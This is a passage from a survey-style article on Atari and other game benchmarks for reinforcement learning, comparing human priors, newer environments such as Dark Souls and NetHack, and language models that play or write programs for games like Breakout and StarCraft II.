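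The second change helps MEME learn many policies at once. Like Agent57, MEME has a family of policies whose value estimates differ greatly in size. It divides each policy's errors by their typical size so that the policies with large values don't dominate training. This lets it train the whole family on every record, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced the record.

The third change is a deeper network that trains well without the usual normalisation layers, which had hurt performance. The last is a separate output for choosing actions. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may switch abruptly when two estimates are close, whereas the new output changes more gradually.

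### Two hours for a person and two hours for a program

The Atari 100k budget is close to the tester's practice time, as Schwarzer and colleagues mention when they describe the benchmark. The comparison is still uneven because the tester already knew many things that help in a video game, such as that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. Forty people finished a simple platform game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of recognisable objects, and needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning agent with a bonus for novelty took about 4 million actions on either version. Disguising the objects barely affected the agent because it started with no knowledge of what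 they were.

For the main experiment they designed a larger game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and recruited 120 people online for each. The players knew the controls but not the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
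|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins that kill | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
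| Objects hidden among many similar blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door without being told to. When the key and door were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. People did worst when they couldn't tell which things on the screen were separate objects worth investigating, so this general knowledge mattered more than knowing what a key is for.

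The 20-minute figure probably understates the effect. Many players gave up on the last version, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Several said they could finish only by memorising the game. Even in that version, players could use some of their usual knowledge, since things still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the player left.

The experiment used a specially designed game, and the same knowledge may matter less in Pong or Boxing than in a game of exploration. The agents also have advantages. They receive the reward as a separate signal, and researchers spent years finding network designs and settings that suit Atari games. BBF also makes about 800,000 updates from its two hours of play. Two hours is therefore a fair limit for comparing agents with each other, but an agent that matches the tester's score hasn't matched how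 a person learns. An agent that falls short may still be learning well from a much worse starting point.

One way to narrow this gap is to give the agent some knowledge before it plays, as Ryu and colleagues did with their video model. On Atari, the model's videos came from expert programs playing the same games, so the agent's head start was closer to watching a skilled player than to having general knowledge, such as what a ladder is. The agent also had ten times as much play to learn from as the Atari 100k limit allows.

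## Newer game benchmarks, and language models as Atari players

The ALE's designers planned for researchers to move on to later consoles once agents played Atari games well. Each of these consoles had hundreds of published games, and the older ones already had emulators. Agent57 arguably reached that point in 2020, but few researchers followed the plan. Most well-known later environments contain either a single game or a set of games that researchers wrote themselves.

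Gym Retro, which OpenAI released in 2018, comes closest to the plan. It gives emulators for several later consoles the same kind of interface as the ALE. Someone still has to find the score in each game's memory, and in many later games the score is a poor guide to how well a person is playing. In Sonic the Hedgehog, a player can collect points without getting closer to the end of the level. OpenAI's 2018 contest on the Sonic games rewarded agents for moving to the right instead. That reward is sensible, but researchers chose it, and the ALE's designers had wanted to leave that choice to people with no stake in the result.

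The StarCraft II environment (2017) uses a strategy game in which players can't see most of what their opponent is doing and have a vast number of possible actions. A match takes many minutes and ends in a win or a loss, so the clearest training signal comes very rarely. The NetHack environment (2020) keeps more of Atari's advantages. NetHack is a free, fast-running dungeon game with its own score, written decades ago for human players. It also generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent can't memorise one. But it is only one game, and it draws its world in text characters.

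For Procgen (2020), OpenAI wrote 16 small games with procedurally generated levels, so that agents can train on some levels and be tested on others. This is close to what Whiteson and colleagues had proposed in 2011, and it deals with memorisation better than sticky actions do. But Procgen is less independent than the ALE, because AI researchers designed its games, its rewards and the ways its levels can differ. Castro finds this kind of experimenter bias in many recent suites written for reinforcement learning.

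### Dark Souls at normal speed

*DSLE* (Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues, August 2026) turns the 22 boss fights of Dark Souls: Remastered, a modern action game known for its difficulty, into separate learning problems. Training is very slow because the unmodified game runs at its normal speed, and the agent, which sees the screen, makes only about four decisions a second. At that rate, 100,000 decisions take nearly seven hours of play, and with restarts a run took between 9 and 41 hours. The full 50 million decisions DQN was given on Atari would take 145 days, or about five days with 30 copies of the game on one powerful machine.

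Dark Souls has no running score for a fight, so the researchers wrote a reward:

$$r = -0.001 + \Delta h_{\text{boss}} - 0.25\,\Delta h_{\text{player}} + 100\,[\text{win}] - 10\,[\text{death}]$$

The two Δ*h* terms are the fractions of health that the boss and the player lost during the step. An agent that dies without hitting the boss gets about −10.25. One that removes half of the boss's health before dying gets about −9.75, minus a small time penalty. This difference is tiny compared with the 10-point penalty for dying, so an agent early in training gets very little sign that it is improving.

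A scripted program won 63 of 100 fights against the first boss by healing when its health was low and otherwise alternating between stepping forward and attacking. DQN won 8 of 2,469 and PPO won 5 of 1,971. No method beat any of the four harder bosses in the main test. Given the budget, I would not read this as evidence that Dark Souls is much harder to learn than Atari.

 The original DQN would still have been taking 64% of its actions at random after 100,000 decisions on an Atari game.

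Dark Souls has one advantage over Atari, that a memorised list of actions is useless even without added noise. When Gezgin's group replayed the same list ten times from the same saved position, the fights had diverged by the twelfth action.

| Environment | Speed | Score signal | Licence | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | Up to 6,000 frames a second on one emulator in 2013 | The game's own score | Open source; the games are commercial | Dozens of commercial games |
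| Gym Retro | Faster than real time | Whoever adds a game defines it | Open source; users supply most games | Commercial games for several later consoles |
| StarCraft II | Faster than real time, but matches are long | Win or loss, or a running score | Users install the game separately | One game, many maps |
| NetHack | Thousands of steps a second | The game's own score | Free, open-source game | One game, a new dungeon each time |
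| Procgen | Thousands of steps a second | Points set by the researchers | Open source | 16 games with generated levels |
| Dark Souls | Real time, about four decisions a second | A formula based on health | Open-source code; users supply the game | 22 bosses in one game |

### Is the ALE used up?

Castro, who co-wrote the BBF paper, describes the case against the ALE before answering it. Scores have become hard to improve, even on the two-hour test, where BBF already averages about human level. Researchers need to show gains, so they have an incentive to move to benchmarks where gains come more easily. Castro accepts that this argument is hard to dispute if the ALE is only a way of measuring performance.

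Defenders of the benchmark reply that researchers want methods that carry over to other problems, so they need to know why a method works, and a familiar benchmark helps them find out. Reviewers know the games and their quirks, so they can judge a claim about Pong more easily than one about steering stratospheric balloons, a real application of reinforcement learning. The games are also varied, and researchers didn't write them. Other groups have extended the suite while keeping it familiar, by hiding parts of the screen to study partial observability, supplying lists of objects in place of pixels, and adding multi-agent play.

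Familiarity alone is a weak reason to keep using Atari, since it would also have kept everyone on Mountain Car. The argument is stronger when familiarity is combined with independence and variety, because none of the five newer environments in the table matches Atari on all three. Gym Retro perhaps comes closest, but fewer researchers know it. But years of tuning on the same games have weakened Atari's independence, and a researcher who wants to know whether a method transfers will eventually have to try it in another environment.

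Castro also disputes the view that large language models have made video games irrelevant to research. He argues that those models rest on decades of academic work by people who weren't trying to build chatbots, and that concentrating on one kind of research means missing discoveries.

Gains on the old Atari games are only partly exhausted. Wayfarer, for example, still fell short of the human tester on six of its ten hard games. Language models also have much room to improve on the old games.

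### AtariBench: language models at the joystick

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, large models that take images and text as input and answer in text, on 20 ALE games with no training on the games. Before each decision, a model gets a description of the game and its controls, the current screen, and short clips of its last three turns and of the last three turns in which it scored or lost a life. It writes a brief thought and then a list of one to ten joystick actions. The emulator carries out each action for three frames, then pauses the game until the model answers again.

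The pause is necessary because these models can take a second or more to answer, while in Assault, a shooting game, an enemy shot can reach the player 0.2 seconds after it appears. AtariBench therefore measures whether a model understands what is happening on the screen, but not whether it could react in time.

Each run lasts 30 seconds, and every model played ten runs per game with sticky actions off. Fu's group counts 30 frames a second, but the console showed 60, so a run covers 15 seconds of play at the console's speed unless their emulator was already skipping every other frame. Short runs keep the cost down. The 200 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro took 27,938 model calls and cost an estimated $522, or $2.61 a run.

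Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models, and random play ranked near the bottom. The researchers also compared the models with publicly available reinforcement learning agents, each trained on a single game. Such agents existed for 16 of the 20 games and came first in 14. In Breakout, where the easiest bricks are worth one point each, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points a run.

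### Why the runs have a fixed length

An ordinary Atari game ends when the player runs out of lives, so a cautious player gets more time to score. To remove this effect, Fu and colleagues restart the game at once if a model loses its last life within the 30 seconds.

They give two pieces of evidence for the change. The first comes from Phoenix, where the player shoots at birds. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash that being hit would cost it a life and that avoiding hits was the top priority, and its average score over a whole game rose from 177.9 to 195.4. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in a similar set of 30 games of Phoenix the standard error of the model's average was 19.5 points, more than the gain. The researchers also sorted samples of the models' written reasoning by aim. With the added sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about survival slightly more often, but Gemini 2.5 Pro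 did so about half as often.

The second piece of evidence is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores varied less from run to run when games had a fixed length. The standard deviation fell from 36.3 to 13.7 points in Demon Attack and from 106.6 to 86.6 in Phoenix, and it also fell relative to the average score in both games. When scores vary less, it takes fewer runs to tell two models apart.

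The fixed window also changes what counts as good play. Dying does little harm to a model's score because a new game starts as soon as it loses its last life, and no model reaches the later stages where a game becomes hard. The scores therefore can't be compared with the human tester's or DQN's.

### Testing whether a score separates players

If every model plays a game about as badly as random, its scores can't rank them. Fu and colleagues therefore checked each game in three ways. The first compares the best model with random play, using the difference in average score divided by the typical spread *s* between runs:

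$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{best}} - \bar{x}_{\text{random}}}{s}$$

If random play averages 200 points, the best model averages 260 and the spread is 60, then *d* is 1. The game passes the first check if *d* is at least 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The second check requires a gap of the same size between the top and bottom quarters of the models. The third measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between players rather than luck from run to run. That share must be at least 14% and statistically significant.

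A game is "strongly separable" if it passes two or three checks and "weakly separable" if it passes only one. Of the 20 games, 18 were strongly separable and two were weakly separable.

The second check is easier to pass than it seems, because the researchers sort the models by the same scores they then compare. If 20 equally good models played ten runs each, the five luckiest would beat the five unluckiest by nearly 0.8 standard deviations on average. A game that passed only this check might therefore not distinguish better models from worse ones. The evidence is stronger for the 18 strong games, since each passed at least one of the other checks. Even for those games, the checks show that some players reliably score higher than others, but not which skill makes the difference.

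### Seeing objects and seeing them move

To find out what the models were getting wrong, Fu and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about screens from ten games. In Fishing Derby, a question about a still picture might ask how many yellow fish there are, and a question about motion might ask which way the deepest fish is swimming. They also asked what the player should do next, once with a short prompt and once with a long one. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models.

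| Model | Still picture | Motion | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Most models did worse on motion than on still pictures, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on motion. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a score near 50% is close to chance. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

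The same weakness appeared during play. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 300 turns by three models, and it found 106 clear mistakes. Of these, 41 came from misjudging movement and only four from failing to explore or misunderstanding the rules. By contrast, DQN never found out what earned points in Montezuma's Revenge.

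Old information also misled the models. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 placed a car to the right of the chicken, where earlier frames in the same prompt showed it, after the car had crossed to the left. The researchers queried the models again in 28 cases where a model might have misjudged positions. The answers contained such an error 11 times with the full history and three times with only the current frame.

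### Newer models on other games

By the time AtariBench appeared in November 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all had successors. GPT-5.6 Sol's 93% on motion suggests that the newer models see movement better, but it earned that score by answering questions rather than playing.

Results from other games are mixed, but newer models do well when the game waits for them to act. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found that leading models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of this turn-based card game and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas months earlier leading models could barely win at all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The same model finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571, according to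 Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

Language models still struggle to choose individual moves in arcade games. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), the smaller GPT-6 Luna played 50 games of a simplified Pac-Man from images, with one maze and no spare lives. It never cleared the maze when it chose one step at a time, but cleared it ten times when software offered it whole routes to choose from. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tasks from Nintendo Game Boy games, is close to what the ALE's designers had in mind. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 49.3%. Models were fairly good at menus and poor at walking up to an object and using it.

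### Models that write the player

A language model can also write a program that plays the game without calling the model again. The program picks each action in microseconds, so the game doesn't have to be paused.

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked GPT-5.4, working as a coding agent, to write a Breakout program with no neural network. Weng, who maintains EnvPool, wanted a way to test game software that took little computation. The agent first worked out which bytes of the console's memory held the positions of the ball and paddle, then wrote code to predict where the ball would land. This version got stuck at 387 points because the ball settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. After studying the recording, the agent added a rule to hit the ball off-centre whenever the program had not scored for a while, which raised the score to 507. Better handling of fast, low balls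 raised it to 839. The agent then stopped the off-centre rule from pulling the paddle away at the wrong moment late in the game, and the program reached 864, the maximum. A later version that read only the screen image also reached 864, using the strategy already developed for the first.

Weng then had the agent do the same for all 57 games without human help, three times using the screen image as input and three times using the console's memory. With the better input chosen for each game, the median score was 83% of the human tester's level. Two standard PPO implementations reached 80% and 98%. Choosing the input afterwards inflates the agent's result somewhat, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running GPT-5.4. The agent's programs were relatively strong in Bowling and Skiing, where ordinary learning agents have trouble with how the games award points. They were much weaker than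 PPO in Atlantis and Road Runner.

Sticky actions were off, so a program could succeed by replaying a fixed list of actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program scored 400 points by following a fixed route of 86 long moves without using the screen, which Weng presents as a failure of the method. It is also unclear what did the learning, because the model wrote a new program for every game and could draw on any text about Atari in its training data.

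In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and speeds, and let it revise its game-playing program after each of up to 20 episodes. In Pong, an early program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, but it kept arriving late and scored −8. The model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and it scored +18 in the next episode. A model that chose each move itself scored −17.

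The programs beat PPO agents trained for 20 million steps in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lost to them in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. They needed far less play, about 25,000 steps for the Pong program. But the object list removes the hardest part of seeing the game, and the reported score is the best episode of each run, which pushes scores up. Revisions often made the programs worse, and 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far.

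### When the game keeps running

Writing a program has its clearest advantage over playing directly in games that don't pause. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 170 tasks from 34 games outside Atari. A model that plays directly must queue enough actions to cover the time it spends thinking. If an answer takes *L* seconds, the queue must hold at least *L* seconds of actions when the model starts, and the new batch must last at least *L* seconds more. The model therefore has to plan 2*L* seconds ahead, so if an answer takes three seconds, it must guess the state of the game six seconds ahead.

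Their small model, trained for this way of playing, made 30.9% progress on the average task, while programs written by a larger model made 47.8%. The comparison favours the programs, since each could use the best of up to eight one-minute attempts, while the small model had one three-minute attempt. On a subset of 31 tasks, though, the larger model did no better than the small one when it played directly, and its programs beat its direct play on 20 of them.

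Newer models don't always write better programs. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), a test on 16 browser games, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.10 on perception and strategy combined, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.22. The strategy scale for each game runs from the worst model's score to the best model's, so these scores are relative to the models tested.

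The strongest models have done much more in StarCraft II. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of the game, its raw interface and an empty file, then tested the finished programs on 16 maps and starting conditions that the agents had not seen. The interface supplies the positions of units as data, so the programs did not have to interpret images. At the highest difficulty, where the built-in opponent cheats, every program by Claude Fable 5 lost all its games. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs, which won 16, 5 and 12 of their 16 games. The best of the three also won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Programs that Astra wrote against an easier opponent won at most one game in six at a harder level.
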